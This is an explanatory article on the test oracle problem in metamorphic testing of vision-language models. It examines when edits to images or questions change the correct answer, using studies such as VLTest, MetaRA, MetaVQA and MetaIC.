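# The test oracle problem for multimodal models: knowing the correct answer after an image or sentence is edited

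## What is a test oracle, and why is one missing after an edit?

The test oracle problem is the difficulty of determining the correct output for a test input. Software engineers have written about it since the late 1970s, at first mostly about conventional programs. It also arises in testing multimodal models, which take in more than one kind of data. Vision-language models (VLMs), for example, take an image and a text and return a label or an answer in words. To test a VLM's reliability, testers often start with an image and a question whose answer they know, edit one or both, and treat a changed output as a mistake. This method is fair only if the edit did not change the correct answer.

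### Three tasks for a vision-language model

A VLM encodes the image and the text as lists of numbers, combines them, and decodes the result into an output. Some VLMs handle a single task and choose from a fixed set of labels, while others connect a vision encoder to a language model and write an answer. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026), a preprint about testing VLMs by editing both inputs, covers eight models of both kinds and three tasks.

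In image-text matching, the model receives a picture and a caption and decides whether the caption fits. For a photograph of a dog running on a beach, the caption "A dog runs along the shore" should produce "match", and the caption "Two men repair a bicycle" should produce "no match".

In visual reasoning, the model judges whether a statement about images is true or false. Duan and colleagues used the NLVR2 dataset for this task. Each input has two photographs and a sentence such as "There are more dogs in the left image than in the right one".

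In visual question answering, the model receives a photograph and a question, such as "What is the dog carrying?", and replies in a few words, such as "a stick". More than one answer can be right, so the VQA v2 dataset includes ten annotators' answers to each question. Duan and colleagues counted an answer to the original question as correct if at least four of the ten annotators had given it.

The reference answer is the answer, or set of answers, recorded in the dataset, while the expected answer is the set of answers that are correct for the input. If the annotators wrote "stick" and the model replies "branch", the output doesn't match the reference answer but may still be correct. For an image and text taken straight from the dataset, the reference and expected answers differ mostly because of synonyms and careless annotation. For an edited image, they can differ completely, because the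 dataset contains no information about the edited image.

### Oracles in software testing

Testing a program means running it on some input and deciding whether the output is acceptable. A test oracle is whatever makes that decision, whether a label, a rule, a person or another model. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), a survey that draws on 694 publications, traces the term to William Howden's 1978 paper *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*. In 1981, Howden described the oracle as an "external mechanism" for checking output, and gave as examples tables, values worked out by hand, simulated results and informal descriptions of what the program should do. The tester Michael Bolton quotes this passage on his blog, DevelopSense, mainly to object that oracles can themselves be wrong. A labelled dataset is a table, the simplest kind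 of oracle on Howden's list.

Some programs have no table of correct answers. Elaine Weyuker called them non-testable, and Barr and colleagues quote her explanation that people write such a program to find out the answer and would not need it if they already knew. In *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, Chen and Tse (2021) also count a program as non-testable if its oracle exists but takes too long to apply. Their example is a program that computes sines to 99 decimal places, where a tester has no simple way to confirm the last digit.

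Weyuker also noticed that testers can often reject an output without knowing the right one. Bolton's example on DevelopSense is a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so 4.2 must be wrong. Similarly, "Blue" can't be the right answer to "How many dogs are there?" A rule like this is a partial oracle, meaning that it can judge some outputs but not all.

Barr and colleagues define an oracle D as a partial function from the record of a test, a, to true (acceptable) or false. They compare it with an imaginary oracle G, the ground truth, which always gives the right verdict and which nobody has except in trivial cases. D is sound if everything it accepts is correct (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is correct (G(a) implies D(a)). An unsound oracle accepts some wrong outputs (missed failures), and an incomplete one can report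 correct outputs as errors (false failures). In general, no oracle avoids both mistakes. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls them the miss and the false alarm, and concludes that an oracle is only a tool that helps a tester decide.

Barr and colleagues sort oracles by their source of information, and most of the usual sources are unavailable for a VLM. A specified oracle needs a formal specification of correct behaviour. Nearly half of the publications they collected (317) concern this type, but nobody has a formal specification that gives the right answer to an arbitrary question about an arbitrary photograph. An implicit oracle relies on signs that nearly always mean a fault, such as a crash, but a VLM doesn't crash when it miscounts dogs. A derived oracle uses documentation, an earlier version, or a second program that another team wrote for the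 same job. Davis and Weyuker called such a second program a pseudo-oracle, and the current practice of having one model grade another is similar.

If none of these is available, a person has to check the output. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider the oracle problem particularly severe for language models because many of their tasks have several acceptable outputs. They also note that labelling by hand cannot keep up with the volume and variety of inputs.

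### Why testers leave the dataset

Testers have an oracle when they use a labelled dataset, because they can look up the label. But the dataset is limited to the photographs and questions that somebody happened to collect, and a model may do well on all of them and badly on the next one. If the dataset is public, the model may also have been trained on it, so a right answer could be a matter of recall. VLM predictions can also change under small variations of either input, as Duan and colleagues note from earlier work, so testers with only one version of each item have little idea of how the model would treat a slightly darker photograph or a reworded question.

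Testers make new inputs by editing a seed, which is an original image and text with a known reference answer. The edited versions, called variants, are easy to produce in large numbers. Duan and colleagues ran one configuration of VLTest on six pairings of model and task, with 100 seeds each, and got 148,314 candidate failures, which are variants on which the output no longer matched the reference answer. But variants have no labels of their own, because the annotators saw only the seeds.

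### Metamorphic testing and the sine function

The standard response to a missing label is metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen introduced in 1998. The tester compares the outputs for related inputs instead of checking whether a single output is right. According to Chen and Tse, the method grew out of the question of whether a test that a program passes is really useless. Chen first intended it as a way to generate further tests from passed ones, but it soon became better known as a way of testing without an oracle.

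The identity sin(x) = sin(π − x), or sin(x) = sin(180 − x) in degrees, lets us test the sine program as follows.

1. Choose a source input, say 40 degrees, and run the program. Suppose it returns 0.6428. The tester need not know whether that is correct.
2. Build a follow-up input from the source input by means of the identity: 180 − 40 = 140 degrees.
3. Run the program on the follow-up input. Suppose it returns 0.6391.
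4. Compare. The identity requires the two outputs to be equal, give or take rounding. They differ by far more than that, so the program has violated the relation and contains a fault.

The tester can tell that at least one of the two outputs is wrong without looking up either sine. The rule that links the inputs and outputs is a metamorphic relation. Zheng and colleagues define it as a relation over two or more inputs and their outputs, R ⊂ Xⁿ × Yⁿ with n ≥ 2, which must hold if the program is correct. Here X is the set of possible inputs and Y is the set of possible outputs. In the sine example, n is 2, and the relation requires y₂ = y₁ whenever x₂ = 180 − x₁.

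Passing such a test proves little because, as Chen and Tse stress, a metamorphic relation is a necessary property of a correct program but not a sufficient one. A program that returned 0 for every angle would satisfy the sine relation. Barr and colleagues use another textbook relation, eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1, which means that a program for the exponential function should give outputs for 0.3 and −0.3 whose product is 1. A program that always returns 1 would pass that test too. The sine test is unsound, because it misses failures, but complete, because it never rejects a correct program, rounding aside.

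Relations don't have to be equations or involve numbers. Barr and colleagues describe work by Zhou and co-workers on web search engines, where nobody knows the full list of correct results. If one set of results should combine two others, it should be at least as large as either. A search engine that breaks this rule has a fault, whatever the correct results are.

### From angles to photographs

Suppose the source input is a photograph of a table with three mugs on it and the question "How many mugs are on the table?" The tester can darken the photograph a little, or reword the question as "What is the number of mugs on the table?", and require the same answer as before. This is an invariance relation. The tester can also remove one mug from the photograph and require the count to fall by one. This is a directional relation, which requires the answer to change in a stated way. Zheng and colleagues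 allow for both when they describe edits that should "preserve—or predictably change" some property of the output.

The VLM tester has one advantage over the sine tester because the seed comes with a label. Duan and colleagues keep only seeds that the model under test answers correctly, so a broken relation indicates an error in the output for the variant.

Comparing outputs gets harder in other respects. A VLM may word the same answer in several ways, so a test that required identical strings would fail a model for replying "3" where it had earlier replied "three". Duan and colleagues therefore convert outputs to a standard form and check whether the result is in a set of acceptable answers. Some models also return different outputs for the same input. For the commercial models in their study, they repeated the calls behind each candidate failure five times and confirmed the failure only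 if at least three of the five outputs were wrong.

Adversarial attacks also edit inputs, but an attacker searches for an edit that makes the model err. A metamorphic tester instead fixes a rule in advance, applies it, and accepts the results, even if the model passes many tests in a row. Co-Attack, one of the attacks on VLMs that Duan and colleagues review, changes the text first and then uses the changed text to guide its changes to the image. A high success rate for such an attack shows that a search can find damaging edits, but it is poor evidence of how often the model errs on ordinary variants, because the search selects for edits that cause errors.

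A method for attacking models can also be used to generate tests. TextFooler was originally an attack on text models. It finds the words that most affect the model's score and replaces them with synonyms. Duan and colleagues use it as a competing method for generating tests.

Attackers need an oracle as much as testers do. An attack counts as successful when it moves the output away from the correct answer, which presupposes that the edit hasn't changed that answer. Attackers usually assume it hasn't if the edit is within some size limit. This assumption is risky when a search scores edits by their effect on the output, because an edit that changes the correct answer will tend to change a good model's output too.

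### A theorem for angles, a condition for images

The sine relation is a theorem. It holds for every angle, and that is why a violation can only mean a fault in the program. No theorem covers the mugs. Duan and colleagues write the invariance relation for a model M, a seed s₀ and a variant s as

A(s) = A(s₀) ⇒ norm(M(s)) ∈ A(s₀)

where A stands for the expected answer and norm for the conversion to a standard form. Given the seed's accepted answers, a computer can check the right-hand side in an instant. The left-hand side is a condition that has no counterpart in the sine test: the relation applies only if the variant has the same expected answer as the seed. Whether it does depends on how the image and the text bear on each other, and a description of the edit alone will not settle it.

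Whether a one-word edit changes the correct answer can depend on the task. To illustrate an invariance relation, Zheng and colleagues change "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" and require a sentiment classifier to return the same label. That is reasonable when the labels are positive, neutral and negative. If the task were to guess how many stars out of five the reviewer gave, the correct answer could well be higher after the edit, and a model that correctly raised its guess would fail the test.

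Directional relations are vulnerable to the same problem. An edit meant to remove a mug lowers the correct count by one only if it removes exactly one mug and does not uncover another behind it. Someone testing a sine function can use metamorphic testing without knowing the correct output because mathematics guarantees how a change in the input affects that output. There is no such guarantee for a photograph and a question, so the tester must determine how the edit changed the correct answer before a comparison of outputs is meaningful.

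## When does editing an image or a sentence change the correct answer?

The invariance relation applies to a variant only if the variant has the same set of correct answers, A, as its seed. If we write the image x and the text t separately, so that the seed is (x₀, t₀) and the variant is (x₁, t₁), the condition is

A(x₁, t₁) = A(x₀, t₀).

Suppose the seed is a photograph of a red car, and the tester recolours the car blue. The correct answer to "How many cars are there?" is still 1, but the correct answer to "What colour is the car?" changes from red to blue. A model has made a mistake if it changes its answer to the first question or keeps its answer to the second. Whether an edit preserves the answer depends on both the image and the question, so no list of image edits can be safe for every question.

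The sets of correct answers before and after an edit can also overlap without being equal. If a man in a photograph wears a hat and a scarf, both are correct answers to "What is the man wearing?" After a crop that removes the hat, only "a scarf" is correct. A model that still answers "a hat" is now wrong, but comparing its answer with the seed's answers won't reveal the error.

### Edits to the image

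*Self-Aug* (2025), a method for adjusting how a VLM generates its answers, matches each question with an edit that spoils it: a vertical flip for "Is the mirror above the TV?", colour inversion for "Are there any green beans in the image?" and a random crop for "Is this photo taken indoors?" Because these examples are meant to find one damaging edit per question, they are less reliable for a tester who needs a harmless one. *Self-Aug* passes over random crops for the green beans question because they don't target colour, but a crop that cuts off the beans changes the correct answer from yes to no.

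Removing an object from an image doesn't change the correct answer if the question doesn't depend on that object. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, used a generative model to delete objects from many photographs. They assumed that an object was irrelevant if neither the question nor the answer mentioned it. If the question was about the colour of a surfboard, for example, they could delete the person next to it. They didn't delete large objects or objects that overlapped with whatever the question was about. Three people then checked 4,960 of the edited items, and in 91% of cases all three agreed that the old answer still held. The items were selected based on inconsistent model outputs, so this figure isn't an estimate for the whole dataset. The assumption also fails for questions like "Is the room empty?", which depends on every object in the room without mentioning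 any of them.

Mirroring an image leaves most objects recognisable but swaps left and right, so the correct answer to a left-right question changes. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) compares models' answers to such questions about original and mirrored images. Depending on the model, the two answers agreed on 8.6% to 46.0% of the questions. A test that required the same answer would therefore have failed every model on more than half of the questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B would have scored best, at 46.0%, mostly because it answered "left" for both images, and each time it did so it was wrong about one of them.

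Developers who train VLMs have the same problem, because they mirror photographs to get more training data. *Pythia v0.1* (2018), the winning entry in that year's VQA Challenge, swapped the words "left" and "right" in the questions and answers for mirrored images. A mechanical swap like this turns "How much cake is left?" into "How much cake is right?" *Augment the Pairs* (2023) takes a more cautious approach, skipping mirroring when a caption contains "left" or "right" and skipping colour changes when it contains a colour word. But keyword rules miss questions such as "What time does the clock show?", which contains neither "left" nor "right" and becomes hard to answer once the clock is mirrored. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on detecting edited regions in images, reports that 5.7% of the editing instructions in its training data had wording that a flip would make wrong.

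Rotations need a different rule. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick out the questions whose answers would change if the image were rotated. It wrongly picked a question about whether a mural shows a woman with her right arm outstretched. Rotating a picture doesn't turn a right arm into a left arm, although mirroring it does. The sorting was still informative. When the researchers rotated the images in 30-degree steps, answers changed much more often for the questions Claude had picked, as they should. They also changed for a considerable number of the other questions, where the change was probably a mistake.

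Edits can also add or damage written text. Rosenfeld and colleagues printed phrases such as "Answer 'Yes'" in red near the middle of images. On the SeedBench benchmark, these phrases changed at least one model answer for 58% of the images with questions about text, compared with 12% to 18% for other question types. The original answer was probably still correct in most cases, because the models chose from fixed options. For an open question such as "What words appear in this picture?", the correct answer would include the printed phrase.

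An editing tool can change the correct answer by accident. Duan and colleagues make their image variants with a VQGAN, a neural network that compresses an image into a grid of codes and then rebuilds it. Rebuilding can alter colours, counts and lettering, and it changed the expected answer for 2% to 6% of the seeds they sampled, before any deliberate edit. They excluded those seeds.

### Edits to the text

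A paraphrase can change the answer by altering a single word. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), which used paraphrases in several languages, instructed native speakers to reject any that flipped a negation, changed a number or a name, reversed a comparison, or swapped subject and object, among other things. Most of these changes matter for the visual reasoning task. If the statement "Every mug is white" becomes "Some mugs are white", it can go from false to true. Duan and colleagues note that statements in this task often depend on counts and quantifiers.

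Editing a question can also change its scope. "How many people are sitting at the table?" and "How many people are at the table?" have the same answer in most photographs of a dinner, but not if a waiter is standing at the table. A tester may overlook the difference after reading only the two questions or looking only at a photograph without a waiter.

A paraphrase can be accurate in isolation and still not fit its context. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), which concerns text-only multiple-choice tests, gives the example of the question "Which two terms are used to describe weather?" A paraphrase changed one option from "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected that the question asked for two terms, which the paraphrase no longer supplied.

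Many testers use a language model to paraphrase questions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B for ten rephrasings of each question that were "semantically equivalent" to the original, and their stability measure treats all ten as equivalent. If a rephrasing changed the meaning, the measure would count a correct change of answer as instability.

### Captions that begin to match

In image-text matching, editing a wrong caption can make it right. Suppose the photograph shows a woman riding a horse and the caption is "A man rides a horse". The correct output is "no match". If a paraphrase changes the caption to "A person rides a horse", the correct output becomes "match".

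Whether making a caption vaguer or more specific can change the correct answer depends on whether the caption was true to begin with. If a caption is true of an image, anything that follows from it is also true, so the tester can safely make it vaguer, for example by changing "Two women play tennis" to "People play tennis". If a caption is false, adding detail can't make it true, but making it vaguer might. An automatic paraphraser that works on the caption alone can't determine which case applies.

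Image edits can have the same effect. Adding a third dog to a photograph of two dogs makes the caption "Three dogs on a beach" true. The caption already nearly matched the photograph, so an image-text similarity score would barely change. Duan and colleagues make accidental matches less likely by taking each non-matching caption from another photograph that has no object categories in common with the first, but this also makes the mismatches obvious.

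### Unclear inputs and missing synonyms

Some edits leave a question without a clear answer. If a distortion makes a street sign illegible, "What does the sign say?" has no correct answer except perhaps that nobody can tell. If a paraphraser produces an ungrammatical question, the model has to guess what was meant. A test shouldn't count the model's output as right or wrong in either case.

Colours are a common source of borderline cases. Duan and colleagues show an image variant with doughnuts in a shifted shade, along with a question about their colour and the reference answer "brown". That answer stays correct after a small shift but not a large one, and people will disagree about where the boundary lies.

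Even when an edit does not change the correct answer, a test can also reject a correct output because it is missing from the reference list. If a model answers "sofa" before the edit and "couch" after it, it will fail if the list contains only "sofa". The condition for invariance still holds, and the mistake is in how the test compares the output with the list.

### Two harmless edits that change the answer together

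Suppose a photograph shows a red car to the right of a blue van, and the question is "What colour is the car?" The tester can make two edits, mirroring the photograph and rewording the question as "What colour is the vehicle on the right?"

| | "What colour is the car?" | "What colour is the vehicle on the right?" |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | red | red |
| Mirrored photograph | red | blue |

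Each edit alone preserves the answer, but the vehicle on the right in the mirrored photograph is the van, so the two edits together change the answer to blue. A model that answers "blue" is correct, but a tester who has only checked each edit separately will report it as a failure.

The rewording is the source of the trouble. "The car" and "the vehicle on the right" don't mean the same thing, and they refer to the same vehicle only because of where it stands in the original photograph. For the joint edit to be safe, two facts are enough:

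- A(x₁, t₀) = A(x₀, t₀): mirroring preserves the answer to the original question.
- A(x₁, t₁) = A(x₁, t₀): the rewording preserves the answer for the mirrored photograph.

Testing the rewording alone shows only that it preserves the answer for the original photograph, A(x₀, t₁) = A(x₀, t₀). The answer may still change if the photograph is edited too. "What colour is the automobile?" comes close to preserving the answer for every possible photograph, and it can be combined with any image edit that is safe for the original question. A tester could accept only such rewordings, but would then have to judge each one by its meaning, without relying on the photograph. Duan and colleagues found that in 8.3% of the joint edits their method flagged as candidate failures, the expected answer had changed although each edit alone preserved it.

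### MetaRA and the mirrored book cover

*MetaRA* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested VQA systems by editing the image and the question together. Each of its four metamorphic relations combines a paraphrase of the question with a different kind of image edit and requires the answer to stay the same. The last column of this table gives an example question whose answer the image edit could change.

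| Relation | Image edit | Question at risk |
|---|---|---|
| General content comprehensibility | Brightness, slight rotation, scaling | "Is it getting dark?" |
| Semantic perception stability | Local changes to colour or texture, partial occlusion | "What colour is the car?" |
| Content preservation consistency | New background or artistic style | "Where is the woman standing?" |
| Implicit information comprehensibility | Added captions, labels or watermarks | "What words appear in the picture?" |

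Xu and colleagues apply all four relations to every seed. They define the edits as preserving the relevant content, so the condition for invariance holds by definition. In practice, it holds only if the editing tools do what the definitions require and the edit suits the question.

For images with a lot of text, they replaced the local edits in the semantic perception relation with a mirror flip. One example is a photograph of a book called *Vermont Beautiful*, with the question "What is the title of this book?" They mirrored the photograph and reworded the question to "What's the title written on this book?" The model returned "TNOMREV LUFITUAEB", which they scored as a failure because it didn't match "Vermont Beautiful".

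There is a good case for their verdict. Mirroring a photograph of a book doesn't change the book's title. People who see a mirrored cover will usually notice the reversal and work out the title, and a user who asks for a title wants one they can look up. On this reading, the expected answer is still "Vermont Beautiful", and the model has misinterpreted the image.

But the model also reported the letters as they appear from left to right, and the reworded question asks what is "written" on the book. If it calls for a transcription, the reversed letters are the correct answer and "Vermont Beautiful" is a correction of the image. The source of the mirror flip gives this reading some support. Xu and colleagues took it from *CLIP in Mirror* (2024), in which Wang, Yang and colleagues chose mirroring because it affects objects and text differently. A mirrored dog is still a dog, but mirrored text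 usually becomes a nonsensical string. They also measured the effect on CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as lists of numbers. The average similarity between the representations of the original and mirrored images was 0.98 for ordinary images and 0.82 after they added text to the images, where 1 means that the representations point in the same direction.

The mirror flip also doesn't fit its assigned relation, semantic perception, which is supposed to use local edits that preserve the spatial layout. The flip affects the whole image and reverses its layout. Xu and colleagues describe it as a transformation "affecting textual semantics", which is hard to reconcile with requiring the same answer to a question about text.

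The first reading is more natural for the original question, while both are defensible for the reworded one. It would be fairest to accept either answer or to ask a question that has only one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did the latter in *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, where they showed models an image and asked what somebody would see or read after turning it by 180 degrees. The answer is clearly the rotated text, so a model that returns the original string is wrong. Accuracy on their controlled text images was close to zero, even for models that could read the text well when shown it directly.

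The treatment of mirrored text could affect *MetaRA*'s overall results. The average failure rate under the semantic perception relation was 11.3% on datasets that involve reading text and 7.2% on general-knowledge datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the text datasets mainly to mirroring, but they don't separate misreadings from exact transcriptions of reversed letters.

They also report no human check of whether their variants kept the original answers. As evidence that their method is correct, they compare it with MetaVQA, an earlier metamorphic test that ranked four models in the same order. But two tests can agree on a ranking even if both count some correct outputs as failures. The comparison is also inconsistent on one dataset. They rank LLaVA-1.5 as the least robust of the four models, but it has the lowest failure rate in the *MetaRA* column, which should make it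 the most robust.

### How often generated edits preserve the answer

VLTest gives a more direct estimate of how often the condition holds, because Duan and colleagues checked a sample of variants before looking at any model's output. Four of the eight models in the study are older models fine-tuned for particular tasks (BLIP, ViLT, BEiT-3 and PaliGemma). The other four are general-purpose models, two sizes of Qwen3-VL and the commercial models GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

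Duan and colleagues used fewer than their usual 100 seeds for the commercial models, which they had to call over an API. They sampled 50 seeds per task and kept the 38 to 45 that the model answered correctly and that were still valid after the VQGAN rebuilt the image. They also limited each seed to 50 single edits and 50 joint edits, instead of 1,000 of each.

These models are well behind the frontier of late 2026. The version of GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, whereas *When Depth Lies* (2026), a benchmark on mirrors in photographs released in the same month as VLTest, includes GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.8-Flash. The study's failure rates may therefore be a poor guide to current models. The models' age matters less for the rate at which edits preserve the answer, because that rate depends on the variants and whoever judges them, not on the models tested.

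Duan and colleagues generate the image variants by changing codes in the VQGAN's 32 × 32 grid. Each cell holds one of 8,192 codes, which work roughly like a vocabulary of visual patterns. The generator finds the 15 most frequent codes in an image and replaces every occurrence of each with another code. The replacement may be a close neighbour or a distant one, so some variants look almost identical to the seed and others quite different.

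For the text, a paraphrasing model first writes five versions of the sentence. A language model then replaces up to five words in each version with words that fit the context and have the same part of speech. It leaves names and numbers alone, although the paraphrasing model may already have changed them. The generator keeps the versions closest in meaning to the original, as measured by a numerical similarity score. Words that fit the same context can easily have opposite meanings, as "left" and "right" do, so this process doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same.

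The researchers sampled 1,000 image variants and 1,000 text variants for each task before applying any filters. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, judged that 86.5% of the image variants and 78.8% of the text variants were valid and had the same expected answer as their seeds. About one image edit in seven and one text edit in five therefore failed the condition for invariance.

These figures are based on a model's judgments, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased towards finding the answer preserved because it sees the reference answer. The true rates could be lower. The figures also apply only to these generators and tasks. The share of answers preserved should be higher when photographs are only darkened slightly, and much lower when they are mirrored and the questions are about left and right.

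## What can be checked without knowing the answer?

A VQA model was asked three questions about a photograph. It answered 2 for the number of fences, 3 for the number of sheep and 4 for the total. We can tell without seeing the photograph that at least one answer is wrong. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this example in *Perception Matters* to introduce MetaVQA, a program that tests VQA models with metamorphic relations. Other researchers have since written relations for image captions, statements about images and robots. Each relation holds only under certain conditions, some of which are easy to overlook.

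### MetaVQA and the giraffes

MetaVQA generates simple questions from a list of the objects in a photograph and their properties, such as colour and posture. The list comes from a detector, a model that finds and names the objects in an image. MetaVQA then edits the question, the image or both.

The table shows its relations for a photograph of one person and two giraffes. Except in the negation row, q is the question "What is the total number of people and giraffes?" V(q, i) is the model's answer to question q about image i.

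| Edit | Relation | Correct answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Split q into q₁ (people) and q₂ (giraffes) | V(q, i) = V(q₁, i) + V(q₂, i) | 3 = 1 + 2 |
| Reorder q to "giraffes and people" (q′) | V(q, i) = V(q′, i) | 3 = 3 |
| Negate "Is there any giraffe?" to "Is there no giraffe?" | V(q, i) ≠ V(¬q, i) | yes ≠ no |
| Cut the image into strips | V(q, i) = sum of V(q, strip) over all strips | 3 = 1 + 2, if both giraffes are in one strip |
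| Insert or remove an object that q doesn't mention | V(q, i) = V(q, i′) | 3 = 3 |
| Remove one of the counted objects | V(q, i) = V(q, i′) + 1 | 3 = 2 + 1 |

Reordering is the safest of these edits, because changing the order of the words doesn't change the total in any photograph. Negation is riskier. If a photograph has no giraffe, the right answer to "Is there any giraffe?" is "no", so the relation requires "yes" for "Is there no giraffe?" But many English speakers would reply "No", meaning that there isn't one. A model that learned from people's answers could do the same and violate the relation.

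Cutting an image tests whether a model finds the same objects when it gets the photograph in pieces. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model counted one microwave in a whole photograph but 0, 3, 0 and 1 in its four strips, a total of 4. For yes-or-no questions, MetaVQA checks that the answer to "Is there any giraffe?" is yes for the whole image exactly when it is yes for at least one strip, and that the answer to "Is there no giraffe?" is yes for the whole image exactly when it is yes for every strip.

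MetaVQA, a method by Yuan and colleagues, needs no manually labelled answers, but it does need labels for the objects' positions so that it can cut a photograph between objects or remove one. Yuan and colleagues took these positions from COCO, a dataset in which human annotators had drawn boxes around objects and traced their outlines. MetaVQA never cuts through a box. It removes an object by covering its box with a white patch, and only if the box overlaps no other. It inserts an object only if the photograph already has one of the same kind, which avoids implausible scenes such as an elephant in a kitchen.

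Mistakes about the photograph's contents affect some relations but not others. If the detector reports a giraffe where there is none, splitting the question still works, because the correct number of giraffes is 0 and adding 0 changes nothing. MetaVQA sometimes asks about absent objects on purpose. Such mistakes are more likely to cause problems when the image is edited. If the annotators missed a sheep and the program cuts through it, half of the sheep appears in each strip, and an accurate model may count it twice. If they missed an umbrella that a person is holding, the white patch that removes the person also hides the umbrella, which changes the correct answer to a question about umbrellas.

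### Someone who walks while reading

When a counting question is split into two parts, the two counts add up to the total only if no object belongs to both parts.

MetaVQA splits questions by property as well as by object, as in "How many standing giraffes and lying giraffes are in the image?" This split works because a giraffe can't stand and lie down at the same time. For people, the program picks two actions at random from a list. Yuan and colleagues give the example of "walking" and "reading", which a person can do at the same time.

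Suppose a photograph shows four people. Two are walking, one is reading on a bench, and one is reading while walking. The correct counts are 3 people walking, 2 people reading, and 4 people who are doing at least one of the two. The relation requires a total of 5. If W is the set of people walking and R the set of people reading, the correct rule is

|W ∪ R| = |W| + |R| − |W ∩ R|,

and MetaVQA's relation leaves out the last term. An accurate model fails this test, while a model that counts the walking reader twice passes. The same thing can happen with colours, which the program uses to split questions about objects other than people. A cow with black and white patches may count as both a black cow and a white cow.

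Yuan and colleagues do not mention this double-counting problem, but it follows from their formula. It probably doesn't explain most of the violations they found. They looked more closely at the split questions for one model, a large version of Oscar. When both things in the question were present in the photograph, the model violated the relation in 89% to 93% of tests. The rates were similar for pairs of objects and pairs of properties, even though objects such as people and giraffes rarely overlap. When neither thing was present, double counting was impossible because the correct sum was 0 = 0 + 0, but Oscar still violated the relation in 50% to 58% of tests. Some of the violations counted for actions and colours were probably correct answers, though.

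There are two simple repairs. The tester could use only pairs that exclude each other, such as standing and lying. Or the tester could replace the equation with an inequality:

max(V(q₁, i), V(q₂, i)) ≤ V(q, i) ≤ V(q₁, i) + V(q₂, i)

With 3 people walking and 2 reading, a total of 3, 4 or 5 would pass. This version holds whether or not the groups overlap, but it misses errors that the equation would catch. If nobody in the photograph is doing both, the total must be 5, and a model that answers 4 is wrong but passes.

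### A model that answers zero

Three of the ten models that Yuan and colleagues tested, ViLBERT and two versions of VisualBERT, answered "0" to most counting questions, whether or not the objects were in the photograph. Always answering "0" satisfies nearly all of MetaVQA's counting relations, even when the answer is wrong. Zero equals zero plus zero, the counts for the strips of an image add up to zero, and the answer stays at zero after an unrelated object is removed. ViLBERT violated the plain removal relation in 0.20% of tests, the lowest rate of all ten models.

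Yuan and colleagues noticed the problem in a preliminary study and added the last relation in the table, Removal+. Removal+ removes one of the objects the question asks about, so the count must fall by one. A model that answers zero for the original image can't satisfy this relation. ViLBERT violated it in 99.74% of tests.

GridFeat+MoVie, the model that won the 2020 VQA Challenge, had the highest violation rate of the ten models under plain removal, at 10.83%, but the lowest under Removal+, at 88.12%. A tester who used only the invariance relation would have picked ViLBERT as the best counter and GridFeat+MoVie as the worst.

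A model that never changes its answer passes every invariance test, like the program that returned 0 for every angle. A directional relation catches such a model because the correct answer changes and the model's answer doesn't, so it makes sense to use both kinds of test.

Directional relations miss some errors too. A model that always counts two objects too many passes Removal+. If the image shows three mugs before the edit and two after it, the model answers five and then four, a difference of exactly one.

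Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz deleted irrelevant objects to see whether models changed their answers. They also made edits that should change the answer, which they called covariant. For counting questions, they deleted one of the counted objects and expected the dataset's answer minus one. The expected answer comes from the label, not the model's earlier output, so a model that answers 4 when two mugs remain fails even if it answered 5 before the edit.

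But a mistake in the label also makes the test wrong. Suppose a photograph shows four birds and the annotators counted three. After one bird is deleted, the test's expected answer is 2, so it rejects the correct answer, 3. Removal+ handles this case better, since an accurate model answers 4 before the deletion and 3 after it. Both tests assume that the edit removes exactly one object. A white patch does this reliably but looks odd, while a generative model produces a more natural picture but may leave part of the object behind.

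### Captions without a reference

An image captioning system describes a photograph without being given a question. Two good captions of the same photograph may have hardly a word in common, so a test can't compare them word for word. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by reducing each caption to the objects it names.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems*, did this in MetaIC, which they describe as the first metamorphic testing method for captioning. MetaIC cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another. Let I(b) be the system's caption for the original image b, I(b′) its caption for the edited image, and Set the kinds of objects that a caption names. If the pasted object is o, the main relation is

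Set(I(b′)) = Set(I(b)) ∪ {o}.

A second relation concerns singular and plural. If MetaIC pastes one cow into a photograph of dogs on a beach, the new caption should mention dogs and a cow. One system produced "two cows", which violates the relation. The tester works out the expected output from the system's earlier caption and the known edit, so nobody has to write a reference caption.

This works only if a good caption of the new image would name everything in the old caption as well as the pasted object. Captions usually cover only the most noticeable things, so a good caption could reasonably omit a distant bird once a large elephant is in the foreground. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by scaling the pasted object to the objects already there and limiting how much of them it could cover.

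The MetaIC study tested five captioning models and a commercial service from Microsoft, and two of the researchers read every pair of captions that MetaIC reported. Precision, the share of reports with a real error, ranged from 84.9% to 98.4%. Two choices tended to raise this figure. The readers judged captions by the COCO instruction to describe all the important parts of a scene, so they could count a missing object as an error even if a casual reader wouldn't mind. They also counted a report as correct if either caption contained an error, even if that error had not broken the relation.

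Most of the false failures came from comparing words. One system called a pasted bird a "parrot", which was right, but "parrot" wasn't on MetaIC's list of objects. Another changed "person" to "woman" after the edit, and both words were correct. MetaIC also rejected "a pair of scissors" because it treated "scissors" as a plural.

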